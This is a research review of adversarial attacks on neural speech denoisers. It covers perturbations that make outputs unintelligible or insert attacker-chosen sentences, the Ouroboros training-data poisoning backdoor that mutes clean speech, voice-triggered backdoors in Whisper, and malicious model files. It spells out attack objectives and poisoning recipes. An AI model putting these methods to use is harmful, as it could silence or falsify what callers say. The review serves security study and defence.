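The STOI scores call for some caution because the attack minimized STOI itself, and a search can exploit flaws in the score it optimizes. Schwarzer and colleagues report that speech with low STOI also sounded unintelligible to them. High STOI was a less reliable sign of intelligible speech, which became a problem when they tried to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence.

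### How much depends on hiding the noise

Making the denoiser fail was easier than keeping the attack inaudible. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked Demucs on one recording under five different limits on the perturbation, and it failed under all of them. Two of the limits capped only the size of the perturbation and ignored human hearing, and attacks under them needed more audible noise to do the same damage. Using the masking threshold without lowering it by 12 dB did the most damage, changing STOI by about −1.4 instead of −1.1, but also left the most noticeable artifacts.

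The attack did similar damage with a limit of 12 dB below the threshold when it used masking before and after loud sounds, and 8.4 dB below when it did not, a difference of 3.6 dB. This comparison uses a single recording, and the researchers judged audibility themselves, although they posted the samples online.

They also repeated the main experiment with the limit at 8 and at 16 dB below the threshold. At 8 dB they could hear crackling in a sample, which disappeared under the tighter limits. Tightening the limit weakened the attack, mostly in cleaner recordings without reverberation, where there is less sound to mask the added noise. At 16 dB the attack still did substantial damage on average.

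### What listeners heard

The first version of the study called the noise imperceptible, but Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not run a formal listening test. For the ICLR version, they recruited 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory for a test covering Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet. They left out Full-SubNet+ to concentrate on the most vulnerable denoisers.

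Each participant transcribed 18 five-second clips containing only common English words. Six clips were attacked but not denoised, six were denoised but not attacked, and six were attacked and then denoised. Participants had no time limit and could leave the box empty if they heard no intelligible speech. They got almost no words right in the clips that were attacked and then denoised, but understood the other two groups reasonably well. With 95% confidence, word accuracy was at least about 46 percentage points lower for those clips than for either of the other groups.

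A few participants are enough to detect an effect this large, so the small number of clips is a bigger limitation. Each denoiser contributed only two attacked outputs, one at a background SNR of 30 dB and one at 50 dB, both with reverberation. This is good evidence that the attack can make speech unintelligible to people, but not enough to estimate reliably how often it would fail on a particular denoiser. For nearly clean recordings without reverberation, the evidence consists of computed scores and the researchers' own listening.

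The other task tested whether people could hear the perturbation. In an ABX test, a listener compares two clips, A and B, with a third, X, and decides whether X matches A or B. One clip in each of 12 pairs contained a perturbation, and neither clip had been denoised. Participants answered correctly 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who heard the difference in 18% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 59% on average.

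Schwarzer and colleagues could not rule out that the 59% score came from guessing. Fifteen people each judged 12 pairs, which gave 180 answers. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce a score this high only about once in 100 tries. They are not independent, because one participant may have unusually sharp hearing and one pair may contain a click that everybody notices. A statistical method that allows for both kinds of variation put the lower 95% bound at 47.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

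Schwarzer and colleagues also could not rule out that participants could hear the noise. If the uncertainty is about as large in the other direction, a true rate near 70% would also fit the data. They accept that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference, and describe the result as preliminary support. Results also varied considerably between participants and between clips, so the 59% average could include some perturbations that are easy to hear and others that nobody can hear.

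The participants were also well placed to notice the perturbation because they worked with sound for a living, typically used good headphones, and had an unaltered copy for comparison. A caller or a clinic receptionist would hear only the attacked version and have no particular reason to suspect it. A perturbation that an expert can sometimes pick out of a pair might well go unnoticed on an ordinary call.

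The perturbations in the listening study stayed 16 dB below the masking threshold, while the main experiment used a looser limit of 12 dB. An attack that can destroy speech under the tighter limit should do at least as much damage under the looser one, so the transcription result also applies to the main experiment. The ABX result does not, because perturbations that are allowed to be louder may also be easier to hear.

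### Why one denoiser resisted

Full-SubNet+ lost less than half as much STOI as Demucs, FRCRN or MP-SENet. Its size does not explain this, since FRCRN has a similar number of parameters and also works on spectrograms, yet the attack destroyed FRCRN's output. Demucs is much larger than either and was no safer than FRCRN. Four models are too few to rule out any effect of size or design, but Schwarzer and colleagues found a more specific cause in the gradients.

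The size of the gradient stayed in single digits for the other denoisers, but for Full-SubNet+ it often grew to 10³⁰ or more, a problem known as exploding gradients. The chain rule multiplies the effects of many successive operations, and a hundred factors of 2 multiply to about 10³⁰.

A gradient this large gives the attacker almost no useful guidance. STOI ranges from −1 to 1, so it can change by at most 2. A gradient of 10³⁰ implies that a perturbation of size 2 × 10⁻³⁰ would produce that whole change. But the smallest step in a 16-bit recording is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The slope can therefore continue only over a distance far too small to matter, and it is a poor guide to the effect of a perturbation of realistic size. Schwarzer and colleagues cut oversized gradients down to a maximum size of 10, which does not help if the gradient points in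 the wrong direction, and the calculation remained unstable.

They do not count this as security because it hides harmful perturbations from one search method without removing them. Many of the attacks on Full-SubNet+ still produced gibberish, so such perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers could get around image-recognition defences that worked by obscuring gradients. An attacker might, for instance, try many small changes and measure the effect of each on the output, without computing a gradient through the network.

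Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that Full-SubNet+ may be more vulnerable to attacks of this kind, but they did not try one. They predict that an attacker could easily overcome its protection, based on earlier research on other models. The prediction is reasonable, and an operator would be unwise to choose a denoiser for its numerical instability. Still, the only published attack on Full-SubNet+ described here partly failed.

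### Damage to the recogniser's transcript

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran the recordings through Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI. The attack used no information about Whisper, which transcribed the results only after the search had lowered the STOI of the denoiser's output.

Word accuracy was 1 minus WER, with a minimum of zero, and the reference was Whisper's own transcript of the clean speech. Across the five measures, including word accuracy, attacked recordings scored about the same as unattacked ones before denoising and far worse afterwards. So the perturbation had little direct effect on Whisper, but the denoiser turned a recording that Whisper could transcribe into one that it mostly could not.

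This is to be expected if the sound no longer contains the words. Switching to another recogniser would probably not help, since human listeners could not recover the words either. An operator would have to change the denoiser, bypass it, or keep the original recording.

The averages combine all four denoisers and every noise level, so they include the partly failed attacks on Full-SubNet+ and recordings too noisy for Whisper to transcribe well even without an attack. Word accuracy also does not distinguish an empty transcript from one full of wrong words, which a voice agent might act on.

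Two of the other measures, NISQA and DNSMOS, are neural networks that rate speech without a clean reference. Their ratings changed less than the scores that use a reference. An operator monitoring live calls would have no clean reference and would have to rely on ratings like these, which could miss much of the damage.

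## Can an attacker choose the words the denoiser puts out?

An attacker who wants to change a message, not just block it, needs the denoiser to produce a particular sentence. At least three research groups have tried targeted attacks on denoisers, and their results seem to conflict. Makarov and colleagues made denoisers output sentences that a recogniser transcribed with few errors. Dong and colleagues reported a similar but less accurate result. Schwarzer and colleagues got high intelligibility scores for outputs in which they could barely hear the intended sentence. Much of the difference probably comes from how loud each group allowed the perturbation to be.

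### Steering a denoiser towards another recording

Makarov and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of recordings of similar length from a test set with six speakers. In each pair, one recording was the user's speech with background noise, at SNRs between −2.5 and 17.5 dB, and the other was a clean recording of the sentence the attacker wanted the denoiser to output. Most pairs would involve two different speakers, so a successful attack would usually change the voice as well as the words.

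The attacker had white-box access to the denoiser g and looked for a perturbation δ that minimized

L(δ) = Σ |g(Y + δ) − T|²

where Y is the spectrogram of the noisy recording, T is the spectrogram of the attacker's clean recording, and the sum runs over all bins.

An energy budget, ε, and a tolerance, λ, limited the perturbation. λ is the number of decibels by which the perturbation could exceed the masking threshold. Smaller values of either are stricter. Because ε is an absolute number, the same budget allows a louder perturbation, relative to the recording, when the recording is quiet.

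The researchers then transcribed the denoiser's output with five large versions of Whisper and averaged the five word error rates (WER). WER here is measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low value means the attack worked, and an unrelated transcript should score around 100%. The search had used no information from Whisper, so the result shows how far an attack on the denoiser alone carries into a recogniser. Five models from one family are weaker evidence than five unrelated recognisers would be.

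| Denoiser | λ (dB) | ε | WER against attacker's sentence | SNR, recording relative to perturbation (dB) | POLQA, input before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | No limit | No limit | 2% | −2.9 | 1.34 |
| Direct mapping | 20 | 10 | 20% | 12.9 | 3.19 |
| Direct mapping | 20 | 6 | 45% | 21.2 | 4.03 |
| Direct mapping | 20 | 3 | 117% | 32.5 | 4.59 |
| Direct mapping | 0 | 10 | 137% | 7.9 | 2.55 |
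| Mask | 20 | 10 | 23% | 12.9 | 3.14 |
| Mask | 0 | 10 | 134% | 8.5 | 2.58 |
| Diffusion | No limit | No limit | 47% | −11.0 | 1.12 |
| Diffusion | 20 | 10 | 80% | 7.9 | 2.80 |

With no limits on the perturbation, the direct mapping model output the attacker's sentence almost perfectly, but the perturbation was louder than the recording. An attacker who can add that much sound could play the sentence instead, so this row mainly shows what the network can produce.

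The rows with λ = 20 and ε = 10 are more informative. Direct mapping had a WER of 20% and the mask 23%, so Whisper transcribed roughly four in five of the attacker's words correctly. The mask cannot fill empty bins, but this hardly protected it, because a noisy recording has energy in most bins and the perturbation adds more. The gap of three percentage points is too small to mean much with 100 pairs. The mask produced lower-quality speech, with a POLQA score of 1.57 against the target recording, compared with 1.81 for direct mapping, though both scores are poor. A person listening to the cleaned audio would probably notice something wrong, but a voice agent would receive a mostly correct transcript of the attacker's sentence.

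The typical attack on direct mapping may have been more accurate than the average WER of 20% suggests, because the standard deviation was 102 percentage points. WER cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide requires a few very large values. For example, if 99 transcripts had a WER of 10% and one had 1,000%, perhaps because the recogniser kept repeating a phrase, the average would be about 20% and the standard deviation about 99 points.

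### How well hidden the attack was

The settings that worked do not support Makarov and colleagues' description of the adversarial noise as "psychoacoustically masked by the original input". At 12.9 dB below the recording, the perturbation has about 23% of the recording's amplitude, and a tolerance of 20 dB lets single bins go far above the masking threshold. The attacked input had a POLQA score of 3.19, where 3 means fair and 4 means good, and no setting with a WER below 25% scored higher.

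The attack weakened quickly as the perturbation got quieter. With the perturbation 21 dB below the recording, Whisper still transcribed a little over half of the attacker's words. At 32 dB below, or about 2% of the recording's amplitude, WER was 117% and the attack had failed. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract's: an attacker with full access to a predictive denoiser can choose the words it puts out by adding noise that is probably audible.

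Tightening the masking tolerance from λ = 20 to λ = 0 should have kept the perturbation below the masking threshold, but it made the perturbation louder overall and, according to POLQA scores, more noticeable. This may be partly because the method shrinks the next step in a bin near the threshold but doesn't pull back a bin that has already overshot. The λ = 0 results are therefore a poor test of whether a truly masked perturbation could work.

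Audible noise might still go unnoticed among the background noise already in the recordings, but nobody has tested this for targeted attacks. *6 Papers at ICASSP 2026* (Mosteller, 2026) links to audio examples that the research group posted, but the study included no listening test.

Whisper transcribed the denoiser's output but not the attacked recording that went in. Without that transcript, it is hard to tell whether the denoiser created the attacker's sentence or amplified a faint copy already in the perturbation. If it amplified a copy, an attacker might get some of the same effect by mixing in quiet speech, without the model's weights.

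The researchers also compared the output only with the attacker's sentence, not with the user's. A WER of 117% means the attacker failed to insert the chosen words, but the user's words may also have been lost, leaving gibberish as in the untargeted attacks. The results for diffusion have the same gap, because a model that resists the attacker's sentence may still fail to preserve the user's.

### Why diffusion was harder to steer

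At λ = 20 and ε = 10, the diffusion model had a word error rate (WER) of 80%, four times that of direct mapping, even though the perturbation was louder than the one used against direct mapping. With no limits on the perturbation, it grew to 3.5 times the amplitude of the recording, and the WER was still 47%.

Makarov and colleagues attribute much of this to random sampling. The model draws fresh random noise z on every run, so the attacker is trying to control g(Y + δ, z) without knowing z. Raising a certain input value by one unit might lower the loss the attacker is trying to minimize by 3 under one draw of the noise, but raise it by 2 under another. The operator's denoiser will then process the finished recording with yet another draw.

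To test this explanation, the researchers had the model use the same noise draw throughout the search. WER fell from 47% to 27%. Direct mapping had a WER of 2% under the same unlimited conditions, so randomness protects the model, but it accounts for only 20 points of the 45-point gap between the two models.

The length of the computation may explain some of the rest. A gradient for the diffusion model has to pass through the network 25 times, and a 150-step search may be too short for a chain that long. WER fell to 22% when the number of sampling steps was cut to 15, and rose to 57% when it was raised to 35. More sampling steps add more fresh noise but also lengthen the chain, so this result fits both explanations.

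Another test fits the randomness explanation less well. Raising the maximum noise level of the diffusion process to 0.7 made the attack easier, with a WER of 28%, and lowering it to 0.3 made it harder, with a WER of 69%. If unpredictable noise were the only protection, more of it should have made the attack harder. The attack may have become easier because stronger noise hides more of the user's speech at the start of the process, which could leave the network freer to generate something else. All of these tests used the attack without limits, so the effect of these changes on a quieter attack is unknown.

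Noise could also protect a model by drowning out the perturbation. *NADD* (2026) makes this argument for the extra noise added at each sampling step in diffusion purification, a defence that passes an input through a diffusion model to remove an attacker's changes. SGMSE+ probably benefits less, because its network also receives the attacked recording at every step, without the added noise.

### Averaging over the randomness

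An attacker who knows that the denoiser is random can prepare for it. Instead of using the gradient for one draw of the noise, the attacker averages the gradients for K draws at each step:

δ ← Π(δ − η · (1/K) Σ ∇L(δ, zₖ))

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of K, so 16 draws reduce it to a quarter but require 16 times as much computing. For 150 search steps on a 25-step diffusion model, the number of passes through the network would rise from 3,750 to 60,000, not counting gradient computation. That is too slow for a live call, but an attacker could still prepare a recording in advance.

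Makarov and colleagues did not test an attack that averages over several noise draws within each search step. Their standard attack did average a little, because each step used new noise and the steps add up. The published results don't show whether a stronger version would succeed. If some perturbation steers the output under most draws, averaging should help the attacker find it. But if different draws require incompatible perturbations, the average will be a compromise that works badly for all of them. The experiment with frozen noise cannot distinguish these cases, because its perturbation had to work for only one draw.

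*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* points out that an attack on a neural audio codec, which compresses sound with a neural network, may fail because the codec removes the perturbation or only because it obstructs the gradient. In its experiments, even an attack that averaged over randomness could make codecs look safer than they were, because it replaced the codec's true gradient with a crude approximation. The diffusion attack had the true gradient, so it avoided this problem, but it was a short search with one random draw per step, which is a weak test of a random defence.

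Makarov and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they say that diffusion models with random sampling are robust "by design". Mosteller repeated the claim of "inherent robustness" when announcing the conference version in January 2026. No follow-up published since appears to have attacked a diffusion enhancer with averaged gradients.

Randomness can also help an attacker who can try more than once, because one draw of the noise may happen to produce the attacker's sentence. An average WER of 80% could come from a few attacks that worked well and many that failed. The outputs' scores on ESTOI, an extended version of STOI, suggest that kind of variation. Measured against the target at λ = 20 and ε = 10, they averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.22.

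### High scores without intelligible words

Schwarzer and colleagues tried three kinds of target: other recordings of the same speaker, recordings of different speakers, and artificial speech from voice cloning systems such as MaskGCT. Their search maximized

STOI(output, target) − STOI(output, original speech)

By this measure, the attack generally worked when the target came from the same speaker as the recording. The denoisers' outputs resembled the attacker's sentence more than the sentence in the recording. The attack did not work with targets from other speakers or cloned voices.

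Even when the output scored above 0.5 against the target, the researchers heard "at most a faint robotic hint" of the target speech. This was their own judgment, since their formal listening study covered only untargeted attacks. But it is easy to hear that a clear sentence is missing, and the researchers had reason to hope for a better result.

The failure is possible because STOI compares only patterns of loudness. A buzzing noise that swells and fades roughly in time with the target's syllables can get a moderate score, so a search that maximizes STOI may produce such a noise instead of real speech.

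By contrast, when Makarov and colleagues attacked direct mapping at ε = 6, the output had an ESTOI score of 0.50 against the target, and Whisper transcribed over half of the target's words. ESTOI and STOI are not interchangeable, but the main difference is probably that this search minimized squared error, so it was not rewarded for exploiting the intelligibility score.

### A warning for eavesdroppers

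Dong and colleagues tested whether their privacy tool could replace a recorded conversation with other speech, such as a warning. They attacked MetricGAN+ with the slower of their methods, which balances keeping the recording close to the original against bringing the denoiser's output close to the target speech.

The worked example starts with a spoken sentence about an insurance company that contested some damages, with background noise as loud as the speech. The target was a clean recording of a different speaker saying "we have to look at everything before we make any final decision". A recogniser from the open toolkit SpeechBrain transcribed the enhanced audio as the target sentence, word for word.

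Across the tested noise levels, WER against the target was 33.75%, or about one error for every three words. This figure's reliability is hard to judge because Dong and colleagues do not give the number of recordings behind it, and they write that the average "can be low to" 33.75%, which could describe a typical result or the best one. They used no model of human hearing and set no fixed limit on the perturbation in this attack. They also do not report how loud the perturbation was in the targeted experiment, so the result cannot be matched to a row in the table above.

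A phone user who wants to spoil a secret recording can accept some hiss, as long as the people in the conversation can still understand each other. But an attacker who wants a clinic to act on a false sentence has more to lose if someone hears the noise.

### Where the studies agree

Schwarzer and colleagues kept the perturbation at least 12 dB below the masking threshold in every bin, while the more successful attacks by Makarov and colleagues could go up to 20 dB above it. These limits differ by 32 dB, or a factor of about 40 in amplitude, although the two groups calculated the threshold somewhat differently. No group has shown a targeted attack that is both intelligible and well hidden.

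Both groups failed with quiet perturbations, but such an attack may still be possible. Makarov and colleagues had a suitable loss but searched for only 150 steps, while Schwarzer and colleagues searched for thousands of steps with a loss that rewarded the wrong kind of output. A long search that minimized squared error under a strict masking limit would be a better test, as would a joint attack that used the recogniser's loss. Schwarzer and colleagues expect better objectives to make targeted attacks feasible soon. Their results partly support this, because the same denoisers were easy to disrupt under the same limit.

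The choice of target sentence may matter as much as the loss. These experiments tried to replace a whole sentence with an unrelated one. To change "Friday" to "Monday", an attacker would need to alter only a fraction of a second and could leave the rest of the recording unchanged, including the patient's voice. This should take much less total energy. A masking limit would still apply in every bin of the altered word, so the change might be no easier to hide. None of the three groups reports testing this, although changing a single word is the more plausible way to deceive a voice agent.

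Poisoning the training data may be another way to choose the words the denoiser puts out, since Zhou and colleagues report that their backdoor can also replace the content of speech.

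## Can an enhancement model be corrupted before it is installed?

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training. A certain kind of input, called the trigger, activates it, and the model works normally on everything else.

Most audio backdoors work only if someone adds a trigger to the sound. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) trained speech recognisers to react to a tone too high for people to hear. Poisoning less than 1% of the training data was enough to make the tone work every time. They also set off the backdoor in an Android app by playing the tone aloud.

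Zhou and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to denoisers, because the attacker does not control the audio users send. An attacker who had corrupted the clinic's denoiser would have to play the tone near every patient whose call they wanted to disrupt.

The argument is weaker for an attacker targeting a single room. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted backdoors in HuBERT and WavLM, general speech models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The triggers were everyday sounds such as a siren or a barking dog. When one loudspeaker played speech and another played the trigger, each a meter from the microphone, a recogniser built on the corrupted HuBERT had a WER of 83%, compared with 25% for one built on the original. None of the nine tasks they tested was enhancement. A siren might work even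 better as a trigger in a denoiser, since users would not be surprised if the denoiser performed poorly on that sound.

### Clean speech as the trigger

Ouroboros, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, needs nobody in the room because its trigger is clean speech. Developers usually train a denoiser on pairs of recordings, with noisy speech as the input and the same speech without the noise as the target. If s is the speech and n the noise, the attacker changes some of the pairs like this:

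(s + n, s) → (s, 0)

In the original pair, the input might be the patient's sentence with a television in the background, and the target the sentence alone. In the poisoned pair, the input is the sentence alone and the target is silence. A denoiser trained on both kinds of pair still cleans noisy speech, but it mutes speech that is already clean.

The attacker ranks all pairs by background SNR and poisons the 10% with the least noise. Zhou and colleagues reason that these pairs contribute least to learning noise removal, so losing them should harm the denoiser least. They trained four denoisers on two datasets and counted an attack as successful if the output was at least about 66 decibels below the loudest possible signal. The table also compares each denoiser's PESQ score on noisy speech with the score of the same model trained on unpoisoned data.

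| Denoiser | Success, VoiceBank-DEMAND | Change in PESQ | Success, WSJ0-CHiME3 | Change in PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SENet | 99.88% | −1.52% | 100% | −2.06% |
| SEMamba | 99.27% | −1.96% | 100% | −2.17% |
| CMGAN | 99.39% | −0.26% | 100% | +1.31% |
| FlowSE | 100% | +1.80% | 100% | −0.09% |

The largest drop in PESQ score was from 3.450 to 3.375, for SEMamba on WSJ0-CHiME3. A developer who tested the model only on noisy speech would have little reason to suspect tampering. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also planted a conventional backdoor triggered by a 64-hertz hum. It succeeded about as often and reduced quality slightly more in all eight cases.

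They conclude that generative denoisers hide the backdoor better than predictive ones, since CMGAN and FlowSE lost less quality and sometimes gained some. This evidence is weak because they give only one score per model and dataset and don't measure how much scores vary between training runs. Quality sometimes improved even after a model lost a tenth of its useful data, which suggests that this variation matters. They also count CMGAN as generative, while *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a study of denoisers placed in front of recognisers, classes it as a masking model. That would leave FlowSE as the only generative model of the four.

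Success against CMGAN depended heavily on which pairs the attacker poisoned. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, it was 99% with the least noisy pairs, 92% with the noisiest and 76% with a random selection. The least noisy pairs may have worked best because they normally train the model to leave nearly clean speech alone, so poisoning them removes the examples that contradict the backdoor. But this does not explain why the noisiest pairs worked better than random ones. In a separate test on CMGAN, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs from 2% to 12%, and success was already high at 2%.

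### Phone recordings and a fixed phrase

The clean speech in these tests came from research datasets, but an ordinary microphone always adds some noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore recorded 60 clips on a smartphone in a quiet room, half in Chinese and half in English, with equal numbers of male and female voices. The backdoored FlowSE muted all 60 clips, and the backdoored MP-SENet muted 58 (96.7%).

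The room's noise level was at most 30 dBA, about as quiet as a bedroom at night. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much noise prevents the backdoor from activating, so it is unclear how many real calls the backdoor would affect. It might affect someone calling from a silent bedroom, but probably not the patient with the television on.

In another version, the target was a synthetic voice saying "this is a test". Whisper transcribed the output as exactly that phrase for 84.15% of clean inputs with CMGAN and 46.24% with FlowSE. Zhou and colleagues suspect that FlowSE did worse because they made its target phrase with a lower-quality speech synthesizer. But they used a different synthesizer for each denoiser, so the difference could also come from the models themselves. The exact-match rule is also strict, because a single misheard word counts as a failure.

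This backdoor produces the same phrase whatever the caller says, so unlike a targeted perturbation, it could not change "Friday" to "Monday" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tried to make selective changes like that with a backdoor in the speech recogniser Whisper, triggered by one person's voice. They trained Whisper to add or remove a "not" when transcribing the actor Judi Dench. It did so correctly in 35% of the clips where such a change was possible, and it became noticeably worse at transcribing other speech. A backdoor that replaced Dench's words with the fixed phrase "I am hacked" was much easier to plant and worked on 90% of her clips.

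### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Zhou and colleagues tried four filters on the backdoored CMGAN. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, left the attack's success rate at 99.88% and lowered PESQ by 15%. Gaussian and median filters, which smooth the sound, reduced the success rate to about 70% and lowered PESQ by 9 to 10%. A Wiener filter worked best, reducing the success rate to 44.42% and PESQ by 4%. An operator might accept that loss of quality, but the denoiser still muted almost half of all clean speech, which an operator would not accept.

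A simpler countermeasure would be to add faint noise to every recording before it reaches the denoiser. The denoiser would then never receive clean speech, and it could remove the added noise along with any other noise. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and the amount of noise needed to stop the backdoor from working is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues tested fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, with clean data amounting to 20%. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the backdoor attack's success rate fell from 99.39% to 84.70% for CMGAN and from 99.27% to 98.18% for SEMamba. On WSJ0-CHiME3, it stayed at 100% for CMGAN and 99.85% for SEMamba. They take this as a sign that the backdoor is deeply embedded in the model.

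A more ordinary explanation may be that the extra training never included clean speech as input, which is the case where the model fails. "Clean data" presumably means unpoisoned pairs, and the input in those pairs is noisy speech. Pairs with clean speech as both input and target would address the fault directly and might remove it much faster, but Zhou and colleagues do not report trying them.

Attempts to remove backdoors from other speech models have had mixed results. Krčo and colleagues removed nearly all of their backdoor from Whisper by fine-tuning it on ordinary speech, even without recordings of the target speaker. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio directly, the same treatment with one dataset reduced the backdoor's success rate only from an average of 46.5% to 32.5%. Yun and colleagues found that their backdoor survived the usual light adaptation to a new task.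 Extensive retraining of the whole model could weaken it, but required a lot of computation.

### Who could poison the pairs

Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker is a third-party data supplier who can modify the training data but knows nothing about the model. This requirement seems modest. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points out that developers often crowdsource speech data, which lets malicious participants upload their own. Enhancement developers use crowdsourced data too. The training set for a 2024 enhancement competition combined five public speech collections, including the crowdsourced CommonVoice, with two noise collections, according to *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025).

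But a contributor of recordings would have trouble carrying out Ouroboros, because developers normally make the pairs by adding noise to clean speech, as *Exploiting Noise Inseparability for Weakly-Supervised Discriminative Speech Denoising Using Noisy Targets* (2026) explains. If a contributor uploads a silent file labeled as speech, mixing it with noise gives the pair (n, 0), which correctly trains the denoiser to turn noise into silence. The contributor could also upload clean speech labeled as noise and hope that the software combines it with the silent file. However, mixing software typically sets the volume of the noise relative to the speech, so when the file labeled as speech is silent, the mislabeled speech would be scaled to zero.

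The attacker therefore needs access to the finished pairs or to the software that makes them. An employee or the publisher of a ready-made dataset could have this access. Ranking by SNR also requires the noisy and clean versions of every recording, which someone who contributes a small part of the data would not have.

Even then, the poisoned pairs should be easy to find. A short script that measures each target's volume would flag every silent one, and silent targets made up a tenth of the dataset in the main experiments. In the fixed-phrase version, the targets contain clear speech, but thousands would contain the same four words, and none would match its input. This is inferred from the design of the attack, since Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone would notice.

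Developers may not check their training data closely enough to notice a poisoned pair. The organizers of the 2024 competition filtered their speech data with voice activity detection and automatic quality ratings, but some noisy recordings remained as "clean" targets. *Less is More* (2025) describes low-quality targets as a known feature of the following year's 2,500-hour training set. These recordings show that nobody checks every target by ear, but not that a poisoned pair would go unnoticed, because they are much harder to detect than silence. Developers are paying more attention to the problem. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026) lists careful selection of training data among the main themes of the 2026 edition, which drew 80 registered teams to its first track.

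Testing with clean audio would also expose the model. Standard test sets contain noisy speech and would miss the fault, but a developer who played one studio recording through the denoiser would almost certainly hear silence. Speaking into a headset might also reveal the fault, but an office is usually louder than the room where Zhou and colleagues recorded, so the backdoor may not fire there. Ouroboros is therefore most dangerous to operators who install a model based on its benchmark scores.

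A narrower trigger, such as one person's voice, would be harder to discover. Krčo and colleagues planted a backdoor in Whisper that is triggered by the voice of the actor Dench. In their main test, it affected under 2% of clips from other speakers, so a developer trying out the model would probably see nothing wrong. They needed only two minutes of real recordings of Dench, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. When they used four other actors' voices as triggers, the backdoor worked less often, at 50% to 68%. A denoiser has to preserve the speaker's voice, so it must keep the information that such a trigger relies on. But nobody appears to have tried this on a denoiser, and Zhou and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of backdoors in speech enhancement.

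### Downloaded weights

An attacker who distributes a finished model doesn't need to get poisoned training pairs past a developer. Many people use denoisers that someone else trained. ClearVoice-Studio, a toolkit for speech enhancement and separation, downloads its pretrained models automatically, according to the survey *Advances in Speech Separation* (2025). In *Bridging the Gap*, researchers placed pretrained copies of CMGAN, MP-SENet and SEMamba in front of Whisper without changing their weights. Zhou and colleagues backdoored the same three designs using the dataset those copies were trained on. If an attacker had replaced the pretrained files with backdoored ones, the *Bridging the Gap* researchers would have installed the backdoor unchanged, and their noisy test recordings might never have triggered it.

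Yun and colleagues tested this route on WavLM and HuBERT. They downloaded the public weights of WavLM but trained HuBERT from scratch. They then planted the backdoor by training the models further on about 115 hours of other recordings, and showed that developers could adapt the corrupted models to new tasks with almost no loss of performance. Without the trigger, a recogniser built on the corrupted HuBERT had a word error rate of 11.4%, the same as one built on the original.

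Research on images shows how a malicious supplier might use an enhancement model to attack the system behind it. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who trains an image denoiser and offers it for download. When a picture contains a trigger, the denoiser removes the noise as usual but adds a faint pattern that makes an unmodified image classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker does not need to know which classifier will be used, because a pattern computed on one often works on others. A speech denoiser might do the same to a recogniser, though no published study appears to have built one. The attack would depend on perturbations transferring between recognisers, and the attacker would still have to get the trigger into the sound.

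### Code that comes with the model

A model file can also contain malicious code that runs on the computer that opens it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10036* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in SpeechBrain, an open speech toolkit. In versions before 1.1.1, an attacker could hide code in a small file that accompanies saved models. SpeechBrain would run the code while scanning the available models, even if the malicious one was never selected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) describes a similar flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit before version 2.3.2. Both are general speech toolkits rather than noise suppression libraries, and both advisories rate the flaw as high severity.

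In May 2022, the developer of NoiseTorch, a popular noise suppressor for Linux, warned users not to trust its downloads or source code because someone had broken into a computer that held his private keys (GamingOnLinux, *Developer of popular noise suppression tool NoiseTorch has dev machine compromised*, 2022). Volunteers reviewed the code, including one who wrote on GitHub that he had to learn the programming language first. They found nothing malicious, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, and the project moved its updates to a different server.

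Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's several million weights, as volunteers might by reading source code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the SafeTensors file format keeps hidden code from running when someone loads a model, but doesn't prevent malicious behavior in the model itself. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also lets publishers sign their models, though few do. A signature would reveal that someone had swapped the file after release, but it would not help against Ouroboros, because an honest publisher could sign a model without knowing that its training data were poisoned.

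## Does a denoiser protect the speech recogniser behind it?

Many attackers compute a perturbation for the recogniser alone. A denoiser might remove this perturbation along with the background noise, so several research groups have proposed denoising as a defence. It often helps against such attackers. In the clearest test, however, a separately trained denoiser gave almost no protection against an attacker who computed the perturbation through both models. Training the denoiser against attacks on both models together worked much better.

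### Attackers who ignore the denoiser

Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, noticed that denoising could counter attacks while they were studying a different defence. They perturbed recordings so that Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed them as "okay google unlock phone and delete files". Denoising removed part of the perturbation, and often all of it, so they suggested that it could be an effective defence by itself. They do not report how often it worked.

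An adversarial perturbation is fragile when the attacker has made it as quiet as possible. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method finds a perturbation that works, then repeatedly lowers the limit on its volume, so the final version is barely strong enough to fool the recogniser. Suppose it moves the recogniser's score for one sound from 4 to −1, and any score below 0 produces the attacker's version of that sound. If a denoiser removes a third of the perturbation and the shift shrinks by a third, the score falls only to about 0.7 and the recogniser gets the sound right. The attacker needs every sound in the target sentence to work, so a few such failures spoil the attack.

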